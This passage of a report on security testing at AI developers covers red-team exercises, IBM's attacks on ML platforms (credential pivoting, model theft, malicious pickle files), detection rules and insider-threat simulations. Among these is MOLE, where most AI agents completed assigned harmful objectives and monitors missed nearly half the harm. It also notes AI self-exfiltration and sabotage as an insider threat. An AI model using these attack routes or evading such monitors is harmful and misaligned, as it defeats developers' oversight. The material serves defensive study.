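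The agents first list the company's systems and scan the code for possible flaws. They identified 37 per cent of the findings as duplicates. They then try to reproduce the flaws in isolated copies of the software, and OpenAI reports that 19.5 per cent of findings were reproducible. Some tests were inconclusive, so the remaining findings were not all false alarms. After this check, the false-positive rate was 0.81 per cent. OpenAI does not give the total number of findings, so outsiders can't work out how many real flaws the agents found.

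The Defense Factory searches for weaknesses rather than imitating an attacker. Its agents can read the source code and an inventory of OpenAI's systems, while an outside attacker starts with neither and most insiders see only a part. The agents try to find every flaw, though a thief needs only one route. They also reproduce the flaws in isolated copies, where the blue team has no chance to notice an intruder. Some attackers don't need a flaw at all, as Ding's account allowed him to open the files he copied. OpenAI could therefore fix every flaw its agents found and still miss an employee like him.

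The two methods partly overlap. The agents work from a threat model and look for ways to combine flaws into a longer attack, which a red team could then try on the live systems. The agents' search also covers far more than a red team, which may follow only three or four routes in 12 weeks. OpenAI's follow-up checks found that some fixes that engineers had merged into the code had not reached all the machines, a problem that matters for both methods. A company that repairs a weakness after a red-team exercise should therefore repeat the attack on the live system before it calls the weakness closed.

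### Talking through an attack

A tabletop exercise is much cheaper than a live attack, and it can involve people from many organisations. CISA held two on AI security in 2024. At the first, which lasted four hours, more than 50 AI experts discussed an incident involving an AI system, according to CISA. The FBI, the National Security Agency, the Defense Department and technology companies took part, and a CISA official told CyberScoop that the aim was to prepare for working together. At the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft guide to sharing information about AI incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the finished guide in January 2025.

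These discussions test decisions that a live intrusion barely tests, such as who may shut down a training cluster in the middle of a run and whether to tell the government about a break-in. OpenAI's executives decided not to inform the FBI of a break-in in 2023, and other executives might have chosen differently if they had debated the question beforehand. In a TIBER-EU test, the question may never come up, because the control team intercepts reports before they reach the police or other companies.

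But a discussion can't test the alarms. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cyber-readiness, argues that checklists and response plans are not enough and that agencies need realistic exercises to expose their blind spots. A company can combine the two methods by giving executives the alerts from a finished red-team exercise in the order and at the speed they arrived. The executives then have to make decisions with the same incomplete information the defenders had.

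CISA lists no third exercise in its AI series, and its role has become less certain. It co-wrote the October 2026 guidance on test environments, but the White House left it out of a new AI task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

The closest European counterpart is a set of three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). At each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a crisis where criminals were using a fictional government-funded AI model to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Later, a rival model appeared with the same abilities, weak safeguards and weights that anyone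 could download.

Participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had no independent way to assess the model and relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Although the scenario concerned misuse of a model rather than an attack on the company that built it, officials would need the same information from a developer after a theft of weights, and they would probably be no better able to check it.

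### What the rules require

For some banks, a live attack test is a legal duty. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo one, and TIBER-EU is a detailed guide to doing it. Where the two differ, the act and its technical standards take precedence, as the ECB (2025) explains. The main rules for AI developers are looser:

| Rules | Status | Insiders | Security testing |
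|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act | Developers include insiders among the attackers they plan to stop, and check the backgrounds of people who could reach unreleased weights | Outside security reviews, red-teaming and rewards for reporting flaws |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company | Large developers publish how they use outside assessors, with no set test |
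| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Largely follows California | Largely follows California |

The EU code, which applies to the most capable models, is the most specific of the three. It also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems or commit sabotage as an insider threat. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The code doesn't specify how capable an insider a company must be able to stop, so it could be hard to judge whether a promise like Anthropic's, which excludes insiders with access to the weights, meets the code.

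California requires large developers to follow the security practices they publish and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. The law therefore enforces a company's own promises, whether ambitious or modest. It does not require red-team attacks of any kind, including those that start with an employee's account. New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. California counts a theft of weights as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a serious theft under that law.

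All three sets of rules focus on models and their weights. An engineer who took only chip and software designs, as Ding did, could do his employer great harm without touching them.

In the United States, the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 encourages developers to work with independent outside auditors. It also encourages them to brief senior executives on a project's risks and involve them in decisions to pause or restart it. According to Johnson, it was the federal government's most detailed advice on securing the environments in which companies test AI models. Those environments are only one part of the development pipeline.

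### How much to publish

An attacker who obtains a full red-team report learns which routes worked. Even after the company has closed those routes, the report may reveal how its systems fit together and which alarms are weak. TIBER-EU therefore uses code names for the firms and restricts access to the reports, and the authority can ask for versions without machine names and network addresses. AI developers have good reason to be at least as careful.

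But if a company says only that it tests its defences, outsiders can't tell whether the test was a 12-week attack that began inside the network or an afternoon spent scanning the website. They have to take the company's word that its defences are good, and it has an obvious interest in saying so.

The TIBER-EU certificate shows how much a firm can disclose without describing the attack. It gives the dates of the test, the functions in scope, the functions not tested, the number of days of active testing and whether the testers were employees. An AI developer could add the testers' starting access, the targets they reached and the time until someone noticed them. For example, it might report that testers with a research engineer's account spent 90 days trying to steal a dummy model and succeeded once, that defenders noticed them after six days, and that the same attack failed after the company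 fixed the weaknesses.

An attacker would learn from this that a research engineer's account had once been enough. That is of some use, though attackers can already see from RAND's published scores that insiders are a promising route. Embarrassment to the company is probably a bigger obstacle to publication than the risk of helping thieves. A developer that can decide after the test whether to publish will tend to announce good results and withhold bad ones, so it should commit to a publication format and date before the red team starts.

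The ECB also lets authorities combine the lessons from many firms and share them anonymously. This works less well for AI because there are few leading developers. If a report described a weakness at one of five companies, a competent intelligence service or staff who had moved between the companies could probably guess which one it was.

The remaining option is to let a trusted outsider see everything and publish a short judgement. Critics told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known non-profits and private research organisations for this work, and asked why the companies don't use established security firms. An established firm would know more about break-ins, but a specialist group may know more about AI agents, and a test of the whole pipeline needs both kinds of knowledge. In either case, the AI company usually chooses the tester and decides what it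 may see. None of the three sets of AI rules creates a job equivalent to that of the authority's test manager in a TIBER-EU test, who approves the scenarios, follows the attack every week and can refuse to certify the result.

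## Attack demonstrations on machine-learning platforms

AI developers publish little about attacks on their own live systems, but security researchers have described in detail how to attack the software that many companies use to train and store models. The fullest accounts come from X-Force Red, a team at IBM that attacks clients' systems at their request. In most of its examples, the attacker needed only the login of someone who worked with models and did not have to exploit a software flaw.

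### How one login leads to the next

A researcher who trains a model often works in a notebook, a web page for writing and running code in small pieces. The notebook server runs the code itself or sends bigger jobs to the training cluster. An experiment tracker records the settings and results of each run, so the researcher can see which version did best. The files from each run, including the weights, go into storage, and a model registry lists the versions the company might put into production.

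These systems exchange data without anyone typing a password, so they tend to hold credentials for one another. In one of IBM's examples, a notebook contained the login for the experiment tracker in plain text. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer*, the later of IBM's two studies, reports that training machines also often hold credentials for trackers and for the company's main data stores. Many companies also set their training machines to fetch the latest shared code and run it automatically, so anyone who can change that code can run commands on machines where they have no account.

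NVIDIA warns that MLflow, a popular free tool for tracking experiments and registering models, has no authentication by default, and that people often start notebook servers with authentication switched off. An attacker who can reach such a server over the network can use it without logging in, so the company running it has to restrict who can reach it.

In October 2025, MITRE added a tactic to its ATLAS catalogue for this movement between systems. The entry in *ATLAS* (2026) lists registries, trackers, notebooks and training pipelines as places an intruder may go next. It also notes that AI agents commonly have more permissions than a standard user account, which makes their credentials especially useful to an intruder.

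### Copying models and data

IBM's first study, which accompanied a white paper of January 2025, covered three commercial platforms that combine most of these systems in one service. Hawkins and Thompson, in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, assumed that the attacker already had valid credentials, and gave an example of how someone might get them on each platform:

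| Platform | How the attacker gets in | What the attacker copies |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning (Microsoft) | Tricks a data scientist into granting access | Models |
| BigML | Finds an access key in public code | Private datasets |
| Vertex AI (Google) | Takes over an engineer's computer and uses the credentials on it | Every model that the engineer can reach |

The white paper also covers altering training data. BigML's keys never expire, so a leaked one keeps working until somebody replaces it.

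Hawkins and Thompson call the theft of a model "model extraction". Academic researchers often use that term for imitating a model by sending it many questions and studying the answers. IBM's attacker instead downloads the model's files, which is quicker and gives an exact copy.

The study is also informative about insiders, even though its examples involve phishing. A dishonest data scientist already has the access that IBM's attacker must first steal, so the last column of the table applies to them but the middle column doesn't.

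Hawkins and Thompson found few public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms. Their white paper supplied rules for five activities: searching through datasets, searching through models, copying datasets, copying models, and poisoning a dataset.

### Altering a model's files

In the second study, Hawkins described seven attacks that X-Force Red had carried out on MLflow, Azure Machine Learning and Amazon SageMaker in exercises for clients.

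| Attack | Access the attacker starts with | Result | Detection rule in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a notebook to MLflow | A data scientist's Azure login | Login for the tracker | None |
| Theft from MLflow | Login for the tracker | Copy of a model | Yes |
| From shared code to SageMaker | Permission to change the code | Control of a training machine | None |
| Through SageMaker's notebook settings | Administrator's rights in SageMaker | Control of the notebook's machine | Yes |
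| Theft from SageMaker | Read-only rights to SageMaker and its storage | Copy of a model | Yes |
| Tampering in SageMaker | The same, plus the right to change stored files | Control of the machine that runs the model | Yes |
| Tampering in Azure | A data scientist's access | Control of the machine that runs the model | Yes |

Some of the attacks in the SageMaker rows require little access. The thief needs no permission to change anything. The attacker who tampers with a model has to change the stored files but needs only read access to SageMaker itself, including its registry. A company could therefore require proper approval for each new version in its registry and still run an altered model because too many people can write to the storage behind it. This resembles the model swap that Banerjee and Aarne describe, and their remedy of signing each checkpoint would help here if the machine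 loading the file checks the signature. Hawkins also recommends integrity checks.

The attack Hawkins calls "model poisoning" uses program code stored in a model's file. Some file formats, including the common pickle format, can hold code alongside the weights, and a computer runs that code when it loads the file. The attacker gains control of the machine and can then read customers' inputs or replace the model. The demonstration is good evidence that an intruder can replace a model's files, but because the attack doesn't change what the model has learned, it doesn't show how hard it would be to give a model a secret loyalty.

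NVIDIA suggests letting researchers use pickle files during development but blocking them elsewhere and converting production models to a safer format. Companies also download models from public sites, where checks vary. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) compared model-sharing sites and found that only Hugging Face scanned uploads comprehensively, and that none fully isolated the custom code some models run when they load.

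### What IBM's successes prove

Each demonstration proves that an attack is possible for someone with the stated access. In the chain formula for an attack path, this means that one conditional probability is above zero, but it could be 5 per cent or 95 per cent. Hawkins doesn't report how many clients the team attacked or how often it failed, so its seven successes could have come from seven attempts or from seventy. He also doesn't report whether any defenders noticed.

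The results also may not carry over to the largest AI developers. Anthropic's two-person approval and its block on outgoing traffic, for example, should stop a thief who has only a stolen read-only login. A developer can find out only by repeating the attack on its own systems.

IBM sells simulated attacks on these platforms, so it has a commercial interest in one of Hawkins and Thompson's main findings, that such simulations are "critical". It has little reason to write about the clients it failed to break into. But the specific claims are easy to check, because IBM released its attack tool and detection rules for free. They are also rather unsurprising, since the thefts used the platforms' ordinary functions, and an account with permission to read a model can read it. A software update can't fix that, so companies have to limit permissions and monitor how people use them.

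### Where the demonstrations are missing

*Towards Secure MLOps* divides the pipeline into three stages and lists attack techniques for each, mostly from ATLAS, with a real incident or a demonstration where one exists. Its list includes neither IBM study. Counting the entries gives this picture:

| Stage | Techniques | Techniques with a case | Different cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and setup (accounts, permissions, shared infrastructure) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
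| Model development and evaluation | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Operations (models in use) | 14 | 11 | 10 |

Models in use have the most cases, probably because outsiders can attack a public chatbot or a face-recognition system without anyone's permission. Every development and evaluation technique has a case, but none of the six cases involves an intruder or employee who tampers with training from inside the developer, and none involves falsified test results. They include internet users who taught a Microsoft chatbot to misbehave, web pages altered shortly before a data collector visited them, tampered models inside phone apps, and a doctored language model on a public site.

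The closest case, described under design and setup, is a red-team exercise on Microsoft's Azure machine-learning service. The team started with stolen credentials for a basic account, worked up to administrator rights, then copied sensitive training data and corrupted the model's outputs. IBM's tampering attacks also help fill the gap in public demonstrations, but they begin with a finished model. There are still almost no public demonstrations on these platforms of the false test scores and weakened release checks that worry AI developers.

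Real attackers have also exploited this kind of software. In the ShadowRay campaign, they broke into servers running Ray, a program that spreads AI jobs across many machines. The servers' owners had left an interface open without authentication, and the attack required no stolen login or knowledge of AI. The survey reports that the attackers compromised more than 5,000 servers, stole training data and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

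ATLAS now labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. MITRE calls a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Testers can use the labels to decide what to try first, but a "realized" technique may still be rare, because the label requires only one incident.

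### Automating the attacker

A red team that repeats an attack by hand will do it slightly differently each time, which makes it hard to tell whether the defences have improved. MITRE's CALDERA platform automates the repetition. The tester installs a small program, called an agent, on a machine in the test network and chooses an adversary profile, which is a set of actions that each correspond to a technique in ATT&CK. A central server sends the actions to the agent, collects the results and uses them to choose the next action. If a search finds a password, for example, the next action might try it on another machine. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) explains in its history of these tools that a fixed script could not do this, because an attacker doesn't know in advance what they will find.

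CALDERA can also imitate ordinary users, so that the attack isn't the only activity on the network, and it produces a report afterwards. It mostly tests what happens after a break-in, since the tester installs the agent. That suits an insider scenario, but security software may react to the agent program, which a real insider would not need. The company would then pass the test without having noticed the theft.

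Arsenal, a plug-in MITRE and Microsoft released in 2023, added attacks on machine learning to CALDERA. According to MITRE's *Arsenal*, the June 2023 version could find model files, checkpoints and AI chips on a machine and access a running model. One of its profiles copied a model or checkpoint out of the network, and the others prepared attacks that fool a model with altered inputs. Its list of actions included none for experiment trackers, registries or notebooks, which IBM later attacked.

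Arsenal then seems to have stalled. As of November 2024, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed its last code change as August 2023. CALDERA itself has continued. In December 2025, it entered the incubator of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many free software projects, according to the foundation's *Caldera Project Incubation Status*. According to MITRE's *Ready for the Next 250 Years* (2026), MITRE will stay involved and hopes that neutral management will attract more contributors.

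The likely successor to Arsenal was still unfinished in May 2026, when Cunningham and Dotter described code for emulating attacks on AI systems. MITRE planned to release the code publicly and connect it to CALDERA through new plug-ins, beginning with the attacks on chatbots. IBM's free tool is a more practical successor for training platforms. It automates stealing models from Azure, Vertex AI, SageMaker and MLflow, and datasets from BigML, but it has no planner to choose among these attacks.

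Other researchers are trying to automate the planning further. *Bounty Hunter* (2025) presents a system, available as a CALDERA plug-in, that emulates attackers autonomously. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) uses language models to turn intelligence about attackers into emulations. *Synthetic APTs* notes that earlier systems built on language models were tested on puzzles or isolated laboratory networks, with no defender responding. Such tests may show that the software can follow an attacker's methods, but not whether a security team would have stopped it.

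### How NVIDIA decides what to test

Automation makes it easy to run many attacks, so a tester needs a way to choose among them. NVIDIA's AI red team begins with the risks the company wants to avoid, and sorts them into technical compromise, damage to its reputation and breaches of rules. It then chooses one or more phases of a model's life to assess, from the first discussions through data collection, training and evaluation to retirement. Finally, it lists the technologies and networks in scope, so that the testers stay out of unrelated systems.

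Within those limits, the team gathers information about the target, looks for ordinary security flaws, looks for weaknesses in the model itself, and considers how someone could use the model to do harm. Most companies would give these jobs to separate departments, but NVIDIA prefers to put security specialists and data scientists on the same team or on neighbouring ones. Some faults involve both the model and ordinary security. For instance, if an application runs a language model's output as program code, an attacker can use a weakness in the model to take over the computer.

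A developer could also use NVIDIA's scheme to record what it has already tested. It might find a dozen assessments of its public chatbot and none of the evaluation phase, which would match the gap in the published cases. The scheme classifies risks and systems but not attackers, so the developer would still have to add a threat-actor profile.

### From an attack to a detection rule

The theft from SageMaker shows how a demonstration can improve a company's defences. Using a data scientist's account, the attacker lists the available models, looks up the details of one and downloads its files. Amazon's activity log can record each of these actions with the account and network address responsible. None of them looks suspicious alone, so Hawkins wrote a rule that searches for an account and address that performed the whole series within 24 hours. When he ran it on the logs, it identified the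 compromised account.

The rule works only if the company kept the right logs. Hawkins advises companies to turn on logging for the storage that holds their models, and to add logging settings when they start an MLflow server. Hawkins and Thompson give similar advice for Vertex AI. A company that runs the attack before it writes any rules will quickly find out which logs are missing.

Hawkins wrote the rule to detect this particular attack, so it is no surprise that it worked. He doesn't give a false-positive rate, which matters because data scientists routinely list, inspect and download models. If each of a company's 200 researchers did all three on one working day in ten, the rule would raise about 20 false alerts a day, or 5,000 a year, and a real theft would be easy to miss among them. The company could reduce the false alerts by applying the rule only to its most valuable models, which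 few people need to download, or only to downloads onto machines outside the training cluster.

The company then has to repeat the test, preferably with a tester who hasn't seen the rule. One of Hawkins's log searches for MLflow matches the name of IBM's attack tool, so a company that used the same tool again could pass only because the search matched that name. The tester should start with the same access but vary the method and the pace.

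The repeat test also needs real colleagues doing their normal work. Splunk, which sells software for analysing logs, describes a small laboratory for attacking a language model, collecting the logs and writing detection rules from them. This makes it easy to draft a rule, but nobody in the laboratory is downloading models for legitimate reasons, so its logs can't be used to estimate how many innocent people the rule would flag.

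The repeat test should continue until someone investigates the alert. Even if the rule triggers an alert within minutes, a thief can still steal the model if nobody opens the alert for two weeks.

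## Simulated workplaces with planted insiders

An insider-threat detector can miss a malicious insider or flag an innocent employee. To count both kinds of mistake, researchers need records of a whole workplace and must know who in it did harm. Few such records exist. Companies keep their activity logs private because the logs contain messages, customer data and trade secrets, and insider attacks are rare even at large companies. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) add in *Chimera* that a large company may produce millions of log entries a day, so labeling each one as innocent or harmful is very expensive.

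Even a company that studies its own logs may label them wrongly. A researcher who had used Google's 2022 records as examples of ordinary work would have trained a detector to classify Ding's copying as normal.

Researchers therefore plant insiders whose actions they know in advance, either in a real company's records or in an entirely invented workplace.

### Planted thieves and an invented company

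*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg, Memory and colleagues, 2013) used two months of monitoring data from a real company, where about 5,500 computer users performed about 5.5 million actions a day. An independent red team invented malicious activity and inserted it among the real records. The researchers then tried to find it using several methods that ranked user-days (everything one person did in one day) by how suspicious they looked.

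At best, the methods ranked a malicious user-day above an innocent one 97.9 per cent of the time. Among the 50 most suspicious user-days, malicious ones were up to 65 times as common as in the data overall. Most of those 50 could still be innocent. If one user-day in a thousand was malicious, 50 chosen at random would contain 0.05 malicious ones on average. The detector's top 50 would contain 65 times as many, or about three, and the other 47 would be innocent.

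Other researchers could not easily repeat this work, because the company's data were private. The CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University offered a dataset in which the company, its staff and their work are all invented. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes how it was made. Version 6.2 covers 4,000 employees over 516 days. A program generates their logins, emails, web visits and file copies by drawing events at random from statistical models of office life. Five are insiders, each with a different script. In one script, an employee looks at job advertisements, approaches a competitor and copies data to a storage device before leaving, which is fairly close to what xAI alleges Xuechen Li did.

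A program that flagged nobody would classify 99.9 per cent of these employees correctly, so accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. Most researchers instead report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of alarms that are true) with recall (the share of attacks caught). Detectors often score above 0.9 on CERT. These high scores may mean that the detectors are good or that the invented company is too easy a test.

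### AI agents as employees

*Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, replaced the random events with AI agents that do office work. It simulated three organisations for a month: a technology company making a video game, a financial firm designing an investment fund, and a medical institution collecting patient records. Each had 20 employees, all played by agents with a role, a personality and their own computer. The agents planned each day's tasks, attended meetings and exchanged emails, and they rewrote their schedules if a meeting changed the plan.

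The researchers based 15 insider attacks on public records of real incidents. Three of these combine several kinds of attack and follow cases from the US Department of Justice. The researchers gave some agents a harmful goal in addition to their normal job. Because they had planned each attack, they could label the resulting log entries automatically. The logs contain about 25 billion entries, covering logins, emails, web browsing, files, network traffic and the computers' internal operations.

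Four standard detectors did worse at spotting these insiders than CERT's. The preprint's summary gives average F1 scores of 0.83 for Chimera and 0.99 for CERT, while the detailed results average about 0.76 and 0.93, a similar gap. The scores are less precise than they look. Twenty employees produce at most about 600 user-days in a month, and Yu and colleagues held back a tenth of the data for testing, so a score for one organisation may depend on about 60 user-days.

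Detectors trained on one workplace were also tested on another. Three of the four trained on CERT flagged every item in Chimera, which is strong evidence that a good score on CERT does not carry over to a different workplace.

The researchers also concluded that training on Chimera prepares a detector better for new workplaces, but the evidence comes mostly from one detector, which scored 0.74 to 0.80 on CERT after training on Chimera. The other three scored between 0.32 and 0.64. The detectors that flagged everything had scored 0.46, so several of these results are no improvement. Both workplaces are also artificial, so a detector that does well in them might still fail at a real company.

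The detectors that flagged everything were right 30 per cent of the time, so 30 per cent of the test items must have been attacks. Attacks are much rarer in real companies, so a detector's precision would be far lower there.

### Fixed facts with written messages

AI agents that improvise may contradict each other. One might say an incident happened at three in the morning while another says nine, and a detector could then react to the mistake instead of the insider. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) avoids this by having an ordinary program decide what happens, when, and to whom. A language model only writes the text of messages and emails, and cannot change those facts.

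The simulation covers 51 days and has three planted insiders. Jordan carelessly leaves a password in shared code. Tasha becomes resentful and looks at other departments' work. Jax steals data and tricks a colleague, Chris, over the phone so he can log in to Chris's account. Each behaves normally until a set day. Of the 2,904 records, 106 come from the insiders' harmful activity, and the rest are ordinary business.

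Flynt used ten language models as detectives. Each model read the records a week at a time and chose employees to investigate, then studied each suspect's full history and gave a verdict. The main score covers only Tasha and Jax, because the first stage requires two warning signs and Jordan has just one. A separate scan for exposed passwords is meant to catch cases like Jordan's.

All ten models identified both Tasha and Jax. Eight also accused Chris, whose account had shown a strange login soon after the phone call. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, noticed that the login came from a device Chris never used, while Chris was working normally elsewhere, and concluded that Chris was the victim. In the final ranking, these two scored a perfect 1.0 and the other eight scored 0.8, losing points only for wrongly accusing Chris.

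That is too little evidence to rank the models, but the mistake matters. A criminal who takes over an account makes its owner look guilty, and a company that only suspends the owner leaves the criminal free. Testers who plant a hijacked account should therefore score whether investigators blame the right person.

Flynt also counted how many of 48 innocent employees each model flagged before the insiders had done anything wrong, and this measure separated the models more clearly. Most models flagged one, but Llama 3.3 flagged 39. Its final score of 0.8 still matched that of models that had flagged one, because the second stage cleared most of the people flagged in the first. A real company would have had to investigate all 39.

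The records also contain clues that a real log would not. A record of stolen files being moved includes the day the copying began, and a record of a suspicious login includes a statement that no normal work should follow it. All ten models traced Jax's theft through its three stages, but the clues may explain much of that success. The scoring, on the other hand, can understate what a model detects, because it accepts only exact labels from a fixed list. When Flynt removed the list from the instructions, Opus correctly described the attack on Chris in its own words but received no credit for spotting it.

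### A detector in use at Google

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Google has used since 2018 to look for insider threats. When an employee opens a document, database table or internal website, the detector compares a description of the employee's role, team, projects and meetings with a description of the people who previously opened the same item. If the two are far apart, the event gets a high score. For example, opening another team's file looks normal for an engineer who works with that team but odd for one with no connection to it.

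The detector learns only from ordinary activity, by contrasting real events with invented mismatches between employees and files, so Google does not need to collect examples of real insiders. Kantchelian and colleagues also argue that such examples would be of limited use, because the next insider will probably have a different target and method.

Google evaluated Facade by mixing a range of simulated insider attacks with the company's real activity, which amounts to tens of billions of actions a year. This is essentially the 2013 design at a much larger company. Facade's false-positive rate was below 0.01 per cent per user per day, and as low as 0.0003 per cent for single events.

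Google needs rates this low because it has more than 100,000 employees. A daily false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent produces about ten false alarms a day, which matches the researchers' budget of ten audits a day. A rate of 1 per cent, which is common in published research, would produce about 1,000. Kantchelian and colleagues accept that a detector with the lower rate will miss more attacks, so the low rate is not evidence that it catches many thieves.

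Facade's use at Google has also provided evidence about real insiders, which no simulation can. Within weeks of its introduction, it uncovered several serious incidents that nobody at Google had suspected. Yet it was already in use when Ding began copying files in 2022, and Google took 19 months to discover him. This may be because Facade looks for behaviour that is unusual for someone in a given role, and Ding's role gave him good reason to open the files he took. If so, improving Facade's scores on planted attacks of the kind it was designed for would not have helped Google catch him sooner. A developer that runs a similar detector should test it with a planted insider who takes only material needed for their own job.

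### A simulated AI lab

Google evaluated Facade in a real workplace, but Facade's threat model covers human insiders and hijacked accounts. *MOLE* (Muhamed and Smith, 2026) instead simulates a frontier AI lab whose account holders are AI agents. The agents ran 150 accounts on nine services over 30 workdays, and the simulation included 12 threats. Muhamed and Smith measured how much of an assigned harmful objective each agent completed and how much of the completed harm a monitor detected.

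In an artificial lab, researchers can let an attack run to the end and measure the harm it does, even if a live red team would have to stop it. They can also repeat the exercise with different models.

Twenty-eight of the 39 agent models (72 per cent) completed most of their assigned harmful objectives. To score high, a model must be both able and willing to carry out harmful instructions. A low score is harder to interpret, since the agent may have refused or may have failed to navigate the lab's services. The difference matters to developers because an incompetent model's next version will probably be more competent, whereas a model that refuses may continue to do so in later versions.

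These agents had orders to do harm, so the 72 per cent is not an estimate of how often AI agents would turn against a developer of their own accord. The closest real equivalent is an agent that an attacker has hijacked or a dishonest employee has told to do harm. For those cases the result is rather worrying, as it suggests that an attacker could use most of the models tested and would not need to find an unusual one.

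In a comparison of monitors that covered single days, the best one missed nearly half of the completed harm. The share of attackers who would escape detection may differ, because harm may be spread unevenly among them and attacks that failed without the monitor's help aren't counted. The result also depends on the choice of threats. If the 12 threats contributed equally to the harm, each would account for about 8 per cent, so a monitor that began detecting one more would score noticeably better without improving against the others.

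The restriction to one day also matters, because a security team can look back over weeks and some attacks are recognizable only over a longer period. Ding copied about two files per working day, so a single day's copying would be weak evidence of wrongdoing. A monitor given a month of activity has more evidence to connect, but also far more innocent work to read. How much the longer period helps probably depends on the monitor, so a developer should test its own monitor on both periods.

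MOLE's insiders are also realistic in a way that the other planted insiders in this section are not. A language model playing a resentful engineer may imitate a human poorly, but an AI agent with an account at a simulated lab is the same kind of insider that a real lab would employ. A developer could run the same exercise with the model it plans to deploy and give it the permissions it would have at work. However, a capable agent may behave differently if it can tell that the lab is artificial.

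### How many alarms are true

A monitor's detection rate is of little use without its false-positive rate. A simulation of MOLE's size, with 150 accounts over 30 workdays, has 4,500 account-days. Suppose each of the 12 threats does its harm on a single day, so that 12 account-days are harmful and 4,488 are innocent. Suppose also that a monitor catches half of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Only the numbers of accounts, days and threats come from MOLE; the rest are assumptions.

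The monitor would then raise 6 true alarms and about 45 false ones. Of 51 alarms, about 12 per cent would be true. In general, if N is the number of account-days, h the number of harmful ones, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are true = dh / (dh + f(N − h))

An account-day that this monitor flags is 44 times as likely to be harmful as one chosen at random, but about seven out of eight flagged account-days are still harmless.

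Investigators could cope with 51 alarms in six weeks. The trouble starts when harmful days become rarer, as they would be in most real companies. The following table keeps the 12 harmful days and the detection rate of one half, and changes the number of accounts and the false-positive rate:

| Accounts, over 30 workdays | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
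| 150 | 1% | 6 | 45 | 12% |
| 150 | 0.1% | 6 | 4 or 5 | 57% |
| 150 | 0.01% | 6 | Fewer than 1 | 93% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 6 | 1,500 | 0.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | 6 | 15 | 29% |

With 5,000 accounts and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, investigators would open 50 false alarms every workday and find a real attack about once a week. They would probably start closing alarms unread. The table overstates the advantage of lower rates because it holds the detection rate constant. A developer that raises its monitor's alarm threshold to reduce false alarms will usually catch fewer attacks.

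False alarms also accumulate for each person. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent account-days at random, the chance that it flags a given innocent account at least once in 30 working days is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent. About a quarter of the staff would come under suspicion within six weeks. In practice, fewer people would be flagged, because the false alarms would fall repeatedly on those with unusual jobs, such as an engineer who works nights to look after a training run.

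AI agents make this problem partly easier. An agent does not mind being investigated, and a developer can pause its account if it accepts some delay. A developer could accept more false alarms for AI accounts than for human ones. But if it runs many more AI accounts than it has employees, even a low false-positive rate would create a lot of work.

### Whether the insiders and their colleagues resemble people

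The invented colleagues and the invented insiders affect different results. If colleagues behave too predictably, a detector will raise too few false alarms in the simulation. If insiders behave too crudely, it will catch too many of them. A design can be realistic in one respect and poor in the other:

| Design | People and time | Source of normal work | Source of the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
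| 2013 study | 5,500 users, two months | Real employees | Red team's invented records |
| Facade | Over 100,000 employees | Real employees | Simulated attacks |
| CERT 6.2 | 4,000 users, 516 days | Random draws from statistical models | Five scripts |
| Chimera | Three organisations of 20, one month | AI agents | AI agents with 15 types of attack |
| OrgForge-IT | 48 innocent employees and three insiders, 51 days | A fixed program, with text by a language model | Three scripts |
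| MOLE | 150 accounts, 30 workdays | AI agents | AI agents with 12 threats |

The main evidence that AI agents can simulate employees convincingly comes from Chimera. Five security experts rated the realism of 100 log entries from each of several datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. Chimera averaged 4.20 and CERT 1.78, largely because CERT's emails are strings of unrelated text. TWOS, a third dataset, was recorded from six teams of real students during a five-day competition and averaged 4.25.

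But the experts judged individual entries, and each email from an invented accountant may be believable even if all 20 employees write in the same style, answer every message and never take a long lunch. False alarms depend on how much people differ from one another and from their own habits, which ratings of single entries can't measure.

Other results from Chimera suggest that the simulated employees' habits depend on the language model used. Yu and colleagues simulated the same technology company with models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The OpenAI version averaged 2,829 internal communications, compared with 349 for Google's and 390 for DeepSeek's. Employees in the DeepSeek version worked until about 10:45 p.m., apparently because they got stuck revising documents and could not agree to stop. A detector that treats late work as a warning sign would give quite different results across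 the three versions.

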